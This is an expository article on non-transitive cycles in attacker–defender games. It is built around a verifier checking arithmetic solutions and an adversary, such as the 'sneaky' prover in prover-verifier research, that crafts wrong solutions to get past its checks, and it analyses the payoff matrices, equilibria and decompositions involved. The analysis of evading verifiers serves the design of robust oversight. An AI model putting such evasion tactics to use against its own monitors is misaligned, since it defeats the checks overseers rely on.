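# Non-transitive strategy cycles in attacker–defender games

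## Attackers, defenders and best responses

A non-transitive strategy cycle is a closed chain of strategies in which each one beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so nobody can rank the three from weakest to strongest. Similar cycles can arise between an attacker and a defender, who have different roles and different strategies to choose from. Spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, and the filter's makers update it. Eavesdroppers tap a line as much as they think they can without setting off its detector. When each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest move, both may steadily improve, or they may return to strategies they used before, having gained nothing.

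In machine learning's version of this contest, a verifier model is trained to accept good outputs and reject bad ones, and an adversary produces bad outputs that the verifier accepts. The idea goes back to interactive proofs in computer science. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these as exchanges in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before accepting. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models for both sides on grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, scored solutions for correctness. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role, as the adversary, it was rewarded for incorrect ones that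 the verifier scored highly.

A good verifier accepts correct solutions (completeness) and rejects incorrect ones, however much work an adversary has put into them (soundness). Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define soundness strictly, requiring that the verifier give no credence to any incorrect solution, whatever its source. Neural networks don't meet that standard, and Kirchner and colleagues settle for a low rate of false acceptances under attacks of limited effort. The contest with the adversary is about soundness, so a verifier could win it by rejecting everything. The game is therefore interesting only if that strategy is ruled out.

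### A verifier with two checks

Suppose a verifier marks solutions to arithmetic word problems and has time for one check per solution. It can redo the sums, or it can compare the equations with the wording of the problem. The adversary has one trick for evading each check. It can misread the problem and then calculate flawlessly, which gets past a verifier that only redoes the sums. Or it can set up the right equations and slip in a false sum, which gets past a verifier that only looks at the wording. (The misreading is not far-fetched. One of the high-scoring wrong solutions that Kirchner and colleagues print has exactly this flaw, a bad translation of words into equations.)

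Each trick and each check is a *pure strategy*, meaning one definite way to play. Give the adversary +1 when the verifier accepts the wrong solution and −1 when the verifier rejects it, and give the verifier the opposite. Whatever one side gains the other loses, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. A *payoff matrix* then holds everything there is to know about it. It has one row per attack and one column per defence, and the entries are the attacker's payoffs:

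| | Redo the sums | Compare with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Misread the problem** | +1 | −1 |
| **Slip in a false sum** | −1 | +1 |

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against one given opponent. Against a misreading, the verifier's best response is to compare with the problem's wording. In *alternating best responses*, the two sides take turns, each playing its best response to only the other's last strategy. In one example, the adversary starts by misreading the problem and the verifier starts by redoing the sums, so the adversary is winning.

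1. The verifier switches to comparing with the wording, and catches the misreading.
2. The adversary switches to a false sum, and gets through.
3. The verifier goes back to redoing the sums, and catches the false sum.
4. The adversary goes back to misreading the problem, and gets through.

The fourth move returns the game to its starting position, so the fifth will repeat the first. Each move was the best one available and raised the mover's payoff from −1 to +1, yet after four moves neither side is better off than it was at the start. Someone who tested the verifier only at the end of its own turns, against the attack it had just answered, would see it catch every wrong solution.

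Game theorists call this game *matching pennies*. Two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Here the verifier is the matcher, since it wins when its check fits the flaw. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, draw such games as a diagram with one node for every pair of strategies and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching. For matching pennies, the four arrows form a ring, which the procedure above follows.

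A *pure equilibrium*, also called a saddle point, is a pair of one attack and one defence such that neither side gains by changing alone. In the diagram, it would be a node with no outgoing arrow, but every node in the ring has one. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) suggest testing for an equilibrium by having all players announce their strategies at once and checking whether anyone would want to reconsider. In each of the table's four cells, at least one player would want to change strategy.

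### Mixing the checks

Players can escape the cycle by being unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among pure strategies with fixed probabilities. Holt and Roth give the example of an inspector who audits at random. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

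The equilibrium of the two-check game follows from a short calculation. Suppose the verifier redoes the sums with probability $q$ and compares the solution with the problem's wording with probability $1-q$. The adversary's average payoff is then $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ for a misreading and $1-2q$ for a false sum. If $q=0.7$, the adversary should always misread the problem, for an average payoff of 0.4. The two tricks have the same average payoff, zero, only when $q=\tfrac12$, so the adversary then has no reason to prefer either. The same calculation from the verifier's side gives a probability of one half for each trick. At equilibrium, both sides therefore choose between their two options with equal probability, and the adversary's average payoff, called the *value* of the game, is zero.

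A value of zero still means that half of the wrong solutions get through, so a verifier with time for one check is not a good one even when it mixes. Mixing only ensures that an adversary gains nothing from knowing the verifier's habits perfectly.

The half-and-half answer also depends on the exact payoffs, unlike the loop. Suppose a successful misreading were worth 3 to the adversary instead of 1. Misreading would now earn $3q-(1-q)=4q-1$, which equals $1-2q$ when $q=\tfrac13$, so the verifier should compare with the wording two times out of three. But every arrow in the diagram would point the same way, and alternating best responses would go round the same four positions. *The graph structure of two-player games* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) builds its theory on which option each player prefers in each situation, ignoring the sizes of the payoffs.

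Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the *exploitability* of a strategy as the gap between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against its worst-case opponent. The original two-check game has a value of zero, so the verifier's exploitability is $|2q-1|$. It is 0 for the fair coin, 0.4 for the verifier with $q=0.7$, and 1 for a verifier that always applies the same check. Throughout the four-move loop, the verifier's exploitability therefore stays at 1, the maximum. Over a full circuit the verifier spends half its time on each check, which is the equilibrium mix, but the adversary faces only the latest check and can always exploit it.

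In a real contest nobody has a complete list of attacks, so researchers can't read the worst-case opponent off a table as they can in a two-by-two game. Instead, they estimate exploitability by freezing the defender, training a fresh attacker against it, and measuring how well the attacker does. Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, did this in every round of a contest between a simulated eavesdropper and a detector on a quantum communication link. The eavesdropper's measurements cause errors in the transmission, and the detector learns how many errors to tolerate before aborting. Bagunu recorded how often the detector caught each fresh eavesdropper and how much usable key survived. This method overestimates the defender's safety if training fails to find the best attack.

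### One list of strategies or two

Rock-paper-scissors has a payoff matrix as well, here with the row player's payoffs:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both players choose from the same list of strategies, so the rows and columns have the same labels. Any two strategies can meet, so "paper beats rock" compares paper and rock directly. Much of the machine-learning work on cycles assumes a symmetric game of this kind. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an influential framework, expressly excludes generative adversarial networks because the game they play is not symmetric. In that game, one network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data.

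A verifier and its adversary choose from separate lists of strategies, so attacks never play against other attacks. "A beats B and B beats C" therefore has no direct meaning if A, B and C are all attacks, and a cycle has to be a loop of replies that alternates between attacks and defences. For example, comparing with the wording beats the misreading, the false sum beats comparing with the wording, redoing the sums beats the false sum, and the misreading beats redoing the sums. The shortest possible loop has four strategies, two attacks and two defences, whereas rock-paper-scissors needs only three. The separate lists are also why the diagrams of Biggar and Shames can use single strategies as nodes for rock-paper-scissors but need pairs of strategies for matching pennies.

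In rock-paper-scissors, any two different strategies can be compared directly to see which is stronger. In the two-check game, attacks can be compared only by how they do against the defences. By that measure, misreading and a false sum are equally strong, because each gets past one check and fails against the other.

### Ladders

A game is *transitive*, and so has no loops, if "A beats B" and "B beats C" imply "A beats C". Balduzzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every strategy $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the payoff of $v$ against $w$ is the difference $f(v)-f(w)$. Under either definition, a new strategy that beats the latest one also beats everything the latest one could beat, so each strategy in a sequence of such improvements beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play, in which a program trains against its most recent version, relies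 on this property. Rock-paper-scissors lacks it, so a program can keep beating its last version forever without getting better overall.

An attacker–defender game can be a ladder too, if the notion of a reply replaces the notion of one attack beating another. Change the example so that the adversary's errors differ only in how well it hides them, and the verifier's checks only in how thorough they are:

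| | Skim | Careful reading | Line-by-line audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obvious error** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Subtle error** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Very subtle error** | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The adversary starts with an obvious error and the verifier starts by skimming, and each side in turn takes the smallest step that works. The adversary moves to a subtle error, the verifier to careful reading, the adversary to a very subtle error, and the verifier to the audit. The movement stops there, at a pure equilibrium, because no error on the list gets past the audit. Going back would never have helped either side, because careful reading catches everything that skimming catches, and a very subtle error gets past every check that a subtle one gets past.

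The "smallest step" matters a little, because an adversary facing a verifier that skims could have gone straight to the very subtle error. Cloud and colleagues faced the same problem when they wanted a ladder of strategies for testing learning algorithms. In a game with a single dominant strategy, a best response goes directly to that strategy, so they chose payoffs that make each strategy the unique best response to the one just below it. Training a neural network is probably more like moving up one strategy at a time, since each round tends to find some improvement rather than the best possible one.

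A few rounds of play between a verifier and its adversary won't show whether the game is cyclic or transitive, because early on each reply beats the opponent it answers in both cases. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who has only seen rock and paper will conclude that paper is the better strategy, and a strategy that looks hopeless may be part of a cycle whose other strategies nobody has seen yet. They add that few games are purely cyclic or purely transitive. Exactly when replies cycle depends on the pattern of wins in the payoff matrix.

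Whether this alternation forms a ladder or a loop matters for training verifiers, because adversarial training usually works the same way. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, describe the standard method for classifiers as repeatedly finding the inputs on which the current model does worst and then refitting the model to those inputs. Each round strengthens the verifier if the alternation forms a ladder, but a loop can return the verifier to a check that the adversary has already learned to evade.

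## When alternating replies loop and when they climb

Suppose every attack either wins or loses outright against each defence, so the payoff matrix contains only +1s and −1s. Whether replies can go in circles then depends on whether the matrix is *nested*, meaning that of any two attacks, one beats every defence that the other beats. The ladder of hidden errors is nested, because an obvious error beats nothing, a subtle one beats skimming, and a very subtle one beats both skimming and careful reading. The two-check game is not nested, because a misreading beats only the verifier that redoes the sums, and a false sum beats only the verifier that looks at the wording.

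In a nested game, improving replies always climb and eventually stop, while every other win–lose game contains a loop of four improving replies. Both claims have short proofs. An *improving reply* is any change of strategy that raises the mover's payoff against the opponent's current strategy, even if it isn't the best one available. In a win–lose game, it always turns a loss into a win.

### Nested matrices

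In a nested game, attacks and defences fit on a single scale. Let an attack's level be the number of defences it beats. Let a defence's level be that of the highest-level attack it stops, or 0 if it stops none. Here is the ladder again, with the levels in brackets:

| | Skim (0) | Careful reading (1) | Line-by-line audit (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obvious error (0)** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Subtle error (1)** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
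| **Very subtle error (2)** | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In every nested matrix, an attack wins exactly when its level is higher than the defence's. If a defence stops an attack, the defence's level is at least as high as the attack's by definition. The other direction needs nesting. Suppose that attack $a$ beats defence $x$. If $x$ stops nothing, its level is 0, and $a$ has a level of at least 1 because it beats $x$. Otherwise, let $b$ be the highest-level attack that $x$ stops, so that $b$ and $x$ have the same level. By nesting, either $a$ or $b$ beats everything the other beats, and it must be $a$, because $a$ beats $x$ and $b$ doesn't. So $a$ beats everything $b$ beats, and $x$ as well, which puts its level above $b$'s and therefore above $x$'s.

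On this scale, each improving reply moves the player who makes it to a higher level. The adversary replaces a failing attack, whose level is no higher than the defence's, with a successful one, whose level is higher. The verifier replaces a defence below the attack's level with one at or above it. Neither player therefore returns to an abandoned strategy, and with $m$ attacks and $n$ defences the exchange ends after at most $m+n-2$ moves. It ends when the losing side has no winning reply, and that position is a pure equilibrium.

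Mathematicians have long known nested matrices by other names, including biorders and Guttman scales. Riguet called them Ferrers relations, according to *A Note on Covering Young Diagrams with Applications to Local Dimension* (2019). With the rows and columns in the right order, the wins form a staircase. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) states the condition for a biorder: if $a$ beats $x$ and $b$ beats $y$, then $a$ beats $y$ or $b$ beats $x$. The definition of nesting compares attacks, but comparing defences gives the same condition. According to *A new approach on distributed systems* (2023), a relation is a biorder exactly when it gives a complete ranking on each of its two sides.

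### Matrices that are not nested

If a win–lose matrix is not nested, there are two attacks, $a$ and $b$, neither of which beats everything the other beats. So there is a defence $x$ that $a$ beats and $b$ doesn't, and a defence $y$ that $b$ beats and $a$ doesn't:

| | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$a$** | +1 | −1 |
| **$b$** | −1 | +1 |

In a *matching-pennies block*, attack $a$ beats defence $x$ but loses to $y$, while attack $b$ beats $y$ but loses to $x$. Starting from $a$ against $x$, the verifier switches to $y$, the adversary to $b$, the verifier back to $x$ and the adversary back to $a$. Each switch turns a loss into a win for the player who makes it. These four replies remain available however many other strategies the game has.

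Changing one entry can turn the ladder into such a game. Suppose the line-by-line audit checks only whether each line follows from the one before, not whether the answer is possible. A solution that puts minus four passengers on a bus may pass the audit, even though anyone skimming the solution would notice the error.

| | Skim | Careful reading | Line-by-line audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obvious error** | −1 | −1 | +1 |
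| **Subtle error** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Very subtle error** | +1 | +1 | −1 |

An obvious error now gets past the audit, so the verifier goes back to skimming. The adversary then switches to a subtle error, the verifier returns to the audit, and the adversary returns to the obvious error. The replies no longer settle where they did before, because every defence now loses to some attack.

Few large win–lose tables are nested. Of the 16 possible two-by-two tables, 14 are nested, as are 230 of the 512 three-by-three tables, but only 6,902 of the 65,536 four-by-four tables (about 11%) and just under 1% of five-by-five tables. A ladder with many rungs is therefore unlikely to arise by chance and needs some other explanation. Real tables are not random, and a shared factor, such as the effort behind each attack and each defence, could make one nested.

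Nesting can fail when success depends on two qualities instead of one. In the two-check game, a wrong solution gets through only if its arithmetic survives the verifier's check of the sums and its equations survive the check of the wording. Either requirement alone would give a nested matrix, but together they give matching pennies. *A Note on Covering Young Diagrams with Applications to Local Dimension* defines the Ferrers dimension of a relation as the smallest number of nested relations whose overlap produces it. The ladder has dimension one and the two-check game has dimension two.

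A similar rule covers contests with more than two outcomes, such as one where a verifier can accept a solution, reject it or pass it to a human. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (Gurvich, 2018) reports that such a game has no improving loops, however the two players rank the outcomes, exactly when every two-by-two block has a row or a column whose two outcomes are the same. With only two outcomes, the blocks that fail this test are the matching-pennies blocks.

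### Payoffs of any size

Most real attacks work only some of the time, so the entries of a realistic matrix are averages between −1 and +1. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) contains a theorem that applies to payoffs of any size. If every two-by-two submatrix of a zero-sum game has a saddle point, an entry that is lowest in its row and highest in its column, then the whole matrix has one.

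The proof takes a few lines. Let $v$ be the value of the game when both sides can mix. Suppose, for contradiction, that every defence has at least one attack that earns more than $v$ against it. Pick the defence $j$ with the fewest such attacks, and let $i$ be one of them. Attack $i$ can't earn more than $v$ against every defence, or the attacker could beat the value just by always playing it. So there is a defence $j'$ against which $i$ earns at most $v$. At least as many attacks earn more than $v$ against $j'$ as against $j$, and $i$ is not among them, so some attack $i'$ earns more than $v$ against $j'$ but not against $j$:

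| | $j$ | $j'$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$i$** | more than $v$ | at most $v$ |
| **$i'$** | at most $v$ | more than $v$ |

This block has no saddle point, which contradicts the assumption. Some defence must therefore limit every attack to a payoff of at most $v$. By the same argument with the roles reversed, some attack yields a payoff of at least $v$ against every defence. The payoff for that attack against that defence is exactly $v$, and it is a saddle point.

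The theorem implies that every zero-sum game without a pure equilibrium contains a two-by-two block without one. Gurvich and Naumova (2024) note in *More on discrete convexity* that a two-by-two matrix lacks a saddle point exactly when both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other. Matching pennies has this pattern, and any block that shares it has the same four-step loop of improving replies. Every zero-sum game without a pure equilibrium therefore contains such a loop. Alternating *best* responses also loop in these games, because they can stop only at a pure equilibrium and there are finitely many positions. Their loop may be longer, however. In rock-paper-scissors it takes six moves, while a four-step loop of improving replies uses only rock and paper for one player and rock and scissors for the other.

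Gurvich and co-authors later strengthened the theorem. As Gurvich and Naumova explain, any matrix larger than two by two that has no saddle point has a row or column that can be removed without creating one. An analyst can therefore reduce a large game one strategy at a time until only a two-by-two loop is left. Loops can also involve many of a game's strategies. One strategy *dominates* another if it does better against everything the opponent can play. Suppose an analyst deletes all the dominated strategies, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on. Biggar and Shames proved that if more than one position survives in a zero-sum game without ties, every surviving strategy belongs to a matching-pennies block.

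All this depends on one side's gain being the other's loss. If the verifier's payoff also falls with the time its checks take, the game is not zero-sum, and it can lack a pure equilibrium even though every two-by-two block has one. Gurvich and Naumova give a three-by-three example. Biggar and Shames show that the smallest two-player game with neither a pure equilibrium nor a four-step loop also has three strategies per side, and that its replies form a six-step loop.

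### A loop beside a safe defence

Shapley's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a pure equilibrium. A game can have both a matching-pennies block and a pure equilibrium, and alternating best responses can then cycle within the block without reaching the equilibrium.

The verifier now has a third option, a quick version of both checks. The adversary also has a third trick, skipping the awkward step, which leaves the error hard to pin down. The payoffs are now averages, so −0.5 means a quarter of the wrong solutions get through, 0 means half, and +0.5 means three quarters.

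| | Redo the sums | Compare with the wording | Quick version of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misread the problem** | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| **Slip in a false sum** | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| **Skip the awkward step** | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The bottom right-hand corner, where the adversary skips a step and the verifier uses the quick check, is a saddle point because neither side gains by changing alone. The adversary earns 0 there and would earn −0.5 with either of its other tricks. If the verifier switched to either of its other checks, the adversary would earn 0.5 by skipping a step. With the quick check, no attack on the list earns more than 0.

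Now let the adversary start by misreading the problem, and let each side in turn play its best response.

1. The verifier can hold the adversary to +1, −1 or −0.5. It compares with the wording, for −1.
2. The adversary can earn −1, +1 or +0.5. It slips in a false sum, for +1.
3. The verifier can hold the adversary to −1, +1 or −0.5. It redoes the sums, for −1.
4. The adversary can earn +1, −1 or +0.5. It misreads the problem, for +1.

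This is the old loop, and the new strategies have made no difference to it. The quick check comes second every time. One of the specialised checks always does better against the adversary's latest trick, so a verifier that looks only at that trick never picks the quick check, although it is the only defence without a serious weakness. (A verifier that answered the average of the two tricks would pick it at once, because against a half-and-half mix each specialised check concedes 0 and the quick check concedes −0.5.)

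The loop depends very little on the exact numbers. If the quick check let through one in a hundred misreadings and one in a hundred false sums, its payoff against either trick would be −0.98. The specialised check for each trick would still do better, at −1, so the loop would continue. Balcan and colleagues proved that adversarial training of some simple classifiers can likewise fail to settle even though a robust pure equilibrium exists.

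### The preference graph and its sink

The matching pennies diagram, a ring of four arrows, is an example of what Biggar and Shames call a *preference graph*. Such a graph shows every improving reply, with arrows both ways when a change makes no difference to the player. They distinguish it from the best-response graph, which keeps only the arrows that lead to a best response.

Alternating best responses visit only four of the nine nodes in the three-by-three game, the pairings of the two original tricks with the two original checks. In the preference graph, each of these four nodes also has a move that leaves the cycle. When the adversary misreads the problem and the verifier redoes the sums, the verifier's best response is to compare with the wording, but switching to the quick check would also help it, lowering the adversary's payoff from +1 to −0.5. The adversary's best response is then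 to skip a step, which raises its payoff to 0 and brings the game to the equilibrium. When the adversary is losing, it can leave the cycle by skipping a step immediately, and the verifier then reaches the same equilibrium by moving to the quick check.

In this game, a player who takes any improving reply does better in the long run than one who always takes the best. If each side in turn picked at random between its two improving replies, play would leave the loop after two moves on average and reach the equilibrium one move later. Biggar and Shames cite Amiet and colleagues (2021), who found more generally that in games with random payoffs and a pure equilibrium, a random walk along improving replies is very likely to reach the equilibrium, while a walk along best responses is likely to get trapped in a cycle. Training that finds an improvement, but not necessarily the best one, may therefore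 escape some loops that perfect optimisation would not. It can't help in the original two-check game, where each position has only one improving reply.

A *sink component* is a set of nodes that no arrow leaves and in which every node can be reached from every other by following arrows. Play that keeps following arrows at random eventually enters a sink component and stays there. A pure equilibrium is a sink component with a single node if either side would do strictly worse by deviating alone. In the two-check game, the sink component is the whole ring. Biggar and Shames proved that every zero-sum game has exactly one sink component.

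Every finite graph has at least one. To see why a zero-sum game can't have two, suppose that attack $a$ against defence $x$ lies in one sink component and $b$ against $y$ lies in another. Consider the two remaining pairings, $a$ against $y$ and $b$ against $x$. Each differs by a single change from a node in each of the two components, and any single change has an arrow in at least one direction. If either pairing belonged to one of the components, an arrow would connect that component to the other, and one of them would have an exit. So both pairings lie outside, and all the arrows between them and the original two nodes must point inwards. Writing $p(a,x)$ for the attacker's payoff, that means

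$$p(a,x) < p(a,y) < p(b,y) < p(b,x) < p(a,x),$$

where the verifier's preferences give the first and third inequalities and the adversary's give the second and fourth. No number is smaller than itself, so there can't be two sink components. The argument needs the two-way arrows for ties. Without them, two equally good equilibria side by side would count as two separate sinks.

In *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, Biggar and Shames (2023) showed that the sink component contains the mixed equilibrium's *support*, meaning every pairing of strategies that can occur when both sides play their equilibrium mixes. In the two-check game, both sides use both of their strategies at equilibrium, so the support is all four nodes of the ring.

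In the three-by-three game, the sink is the single node where the adversary skips the step and the verifier runs the quick check. Either change by the adversary would lower its payoff from 0 to −0.5, and either change by the verifier would raise the adversary's payoff to 0.5, so no arrow leads out. The best-response loop lies entirely outside the sink. Deleting every arrow that isn't a best response removes the loop's exits and makes it a second trap. Biggar and Shames found the same pattern in a three-by-three game without ties that they call the Inner Diamond.

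Which trap matters in practice depends on how the players learn. Biggar and Shames studied the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far it outperforms the player's average. In any zero-sum game, if every strategy starts with a positive share, this process ends up among mixtures of positions in the sink component. Players who adjust gradually in this way would reach the equilibrium of the three-by-three game, while players who switch completely to the best response would circle forever. When the sink is itself a ring, as in matching pennies, the replicator dynamic also keeps circulating.

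### Ties

The quick check was slightly worse than a specialised check against each trick. Suppose instead that the verifier can afford to do both checks in full:

| | Redo the sums | Compare with the wording | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misread the problem** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Slip in a false sum** | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Comparing with the wording and doing both checks have the same payoff against a misreading. The first is a narrow patch and the second is a general fix, but a verifier that considers only the latest attack has no reason to prefer either. If it breaks such ties in favour of the narrow patch, perhaps because that is simpler, the familiar loop follows, whereas favouring the general fix ends the contest after one move. The verifier could favour the general fix by choosing, among the defences that stop the latest attack, one that also stops the most earlier attacks.

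Even a verifier that has found the general fix can lose it again. As long as the adversary keeps misreading problems, the verifier loses nothing by dropping the check of the sums, and a training process that doesn't distinguish between the two options may drift from one to the other. The adversary then has a winning reply, and the loop resumes. In the preference graph, two-way arrows connect the general fix to the narrow patches, so all six nodes belong to the sink component, which contains both the equilibrium and the loop. Gurvich and Naumova use the same matrix, with different numbers and the columns in another order, to illustrate a related hazard. The matrix has two saddle points, both in the column of the general fix, and deleting that column leaves a matrix with none.

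A nested game has many ties, but they can't cause a loop because every improving reply moves up the scale. A tie-breaking rule affects only how quickly the players reach the top.

### Who moves first

When the two sides alternate best responses, they have the same role, but in practice one often has to commit first. A company that releases a verifier fixes the verifier's behaviour for a while, and attackers can study it before they choose a trick. The defender should therefore work out how much the best attack against each defence would earn and deploy the one with the lowest figure, rather than the best response to the previous attack.

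In the three-by-three game, the worst cases are +1 for redoing the sums, +1 for comparing with the wording and 0 for the quick check. A verifier that chooses by worst case picks the quick check immediately, so no loop starts. A verifier unaware of skipped steps would make the same choice, but would at first expect a worst case of −0.5 instead of the true 0. The rule also breaks the tie between patch and fix in favor of the fix, because the worst case is −1 for doing both checks and +1 for either patch.

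If $a_{ij}$ is the attacker's payoff for attack $i$ against defence $j$, two numbers describe what the order of moves is worth:

$$V_{\text{upper}}=\min_j\max_i a_{ij},\qquad V_{\text{lower}}=\max_i\min_j a_{ij}.$$

The upper value is what the attacker earns when the defender commits first, choosing the defence with the best worst case. The lower value is what the attacker earns when it commits first and the defender replies. The gap between them, $V_{\text{upper}}-V_{\text{lower}}$, is never negative, because seeing the opponent's choice can't hurt. In matching pennies, the attacker can earn +1 against any defence it sees, so the upper value is 1. The defender can hold the attacker to −1 against any attack it sees, so the lower value is −1. The gap is therefore 2, the full difference between a win and a loss, and whoever moves second wins.

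As Gurvich and Naumova note, the gap is zero exactly when the matrix has a saddle point. It also disappears when both sides can use mixed strategies, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* derives from a fixed-point theorem in topology. In the two-check game, the verifier can safely announce that it will toss a fair coin, but it has to keep the result of each toss secret. An attacker that can find out which check its solution will face is again playing against a pure strategy and wins every time.

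A gap of zero means that a good fixed defence exists, but the players may not find it. The three-by-three game has a gap of zero, yet its best responses still cycle.

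## Splitting a game into a ranked part and a cyclic part

Most games have both a ranked part and a cyclic part. Some attacks are better than others against almost every defence, and some also do unusually well against particular defences. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game, in which one rating per strategy accounts for every result, and a cyclic game, in which each strategy's wins and losses cancel out.

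### Ratings and what they leave over

Write $\phi(v,w)$ for the payoff of strategy $v$ against strategy $w$. In a symmetric zero-sum game, $\phi(v,w)=-\phi(w,v)$. The rating of a strategy is its average payoff against all $n$ strategies on the list, itself included, and the cyclic part $c$ is whatever the ratings fail to explain:

$$f(v)=\frac1n\sum_w \phi(v,w),\qquad \phi(v,w)=\underbrace{f(v)-f(w)}_{\text{transitive}}+\underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}},\qquad \sum_w c(v,w)=0.$$

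The split is unique. The ratings average to zero because every payoff appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Averaging the middle equation over all opponents $w$ therefore leaves only $f(v)$ on the right.

As an example, take rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, where rock wins 4 from scissors and the other two wins are worth 1:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
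| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −4 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

By the ratings, rock should beat paper by 1, paper should beat scissors by 1, and rock should beat scissors by 2. Subtracting these differences from the actual payoffs leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors with every win worth 2. The game is the sum of a ranking and a cycle, and the cycle is large enough to reverse two of the three predicted results.

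The ratings are also a poor guide to what to play. Rock has the highest rating, but at equilibrium each player chooses paper two-thirds of the time and rock and scissors one-sixth of the time each.

Ratings also depend on which strategies are included. Balduzzi and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of scissors. The rules are the same, but rock's average rises to ¼ and paper's falls to −¼, so a ranking appears where there was none. Collections of attacks often contain many near-duplicates, which distort averages in the same way.

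### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues' standard example of a purely cyclic game is the *disc game*. Each strategy is a point in a disc around the origin, and the payoff is

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1=|v|\,|w|\sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. A strategy beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything less than half a turn behind. Averaged over the whole disc, its wins and losses cancel, so every rating is zero.

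Rock-paper-scissors fits into the disc as a triangle, with rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240°. On a circle of radius $R$, each win is worth $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}R^2$, so a radius of about 1.07 gives the usual payoff of 1. Shrinking the triangle towards the centre makes every match closer to a draw without changing who beats whom.

### Letting each player play both roles

None of this applies directly to a verifier and its adversary, whose game is not symmetric. To make it symmetric, let every player hold one attack and one defence, and let two players meet twice, once in each role. If $p(a,x)$ is the attacker's payoff for attack $a$ against defence $x$, the average result for a player with $(a,x)$ against a player with $(b,y)$ is

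$$\Phi\big((a,x),(b,y)\big)=\tfrac12\big[p(a,y)-p(b,x)\big].$$

Swapping the players reverses the sign, so this is a symmetric zero-sum game. In the two-check game there are two tricks and two checks, and therefore four possible players:

| | Misread, sums | Misread, wording | False sum, wording | False sum, sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misread, sums** | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Misread, wording** | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
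| **False sum, wording** | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **False sum, sums** | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The first two players in the table both misread the problem, but the first checks the sums and the second checks the wording. The second player catches the first's misreading, while its own goes undetected, so it wins both meetings. Going down the table, each player beats the one above it, and the first beats the last. Players two steps apart draw, because either both attacks succeed or both fail. Every rating is zero, so matching pennies has become a pure four-cycle. The cycle fits in the disc exactly, as four points a quarter turn apart on a circle of radius 1.

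This cycle is the same as the ring of improving replies. When two players differ only in their attack, their match in effect compares the two attacks against the same defence, and an adversary would switch to the winning attack. The same holds for defences.

The drawback is size, since pairing each of 50 attacks with each of 50 defences makes 2,500 players. Most of those pairs are also artificial, because nobody trains a verifier and an adversary as a single player.

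### Row effects, column effects and a remainder

A more economical method works on the payoff matrix itself. It gives each attack and each defence one number and treats what is left as cyclic:

$$p_{ij}=\mu+r_i+c_j+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the whole matrix, $r_i$ is the average of row $i$ minus $\mu$, and $c_j$ is the average of column $j$ minus $\mu$. The remainder $e_{ij}$ sums to zero along every row and every column. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance and $e_{ij}$ the interaction. The sum of squared deviations from $\mu$ splits into row, column and remainder shares, which add up to 100%.

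The two methods always agree on whether a game has a cyclic part. In the game where everyone plays both roles, a player with attack $i$ and defence $j$ has rating $\tfrac12(r_i-c_j)$, and the cyclic part is built entirely from the remainders.

Now score a successful attack as 1 and a failed one as 0. Matching pennies then has rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

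Every row and column has the same average, so their effects are all zero and the remainder contains all the variation, as it should for a purely cyclic game.

For comparison, take the smallest ladder, with rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$: the subtle and very subtle errors against skimming and careful reading.

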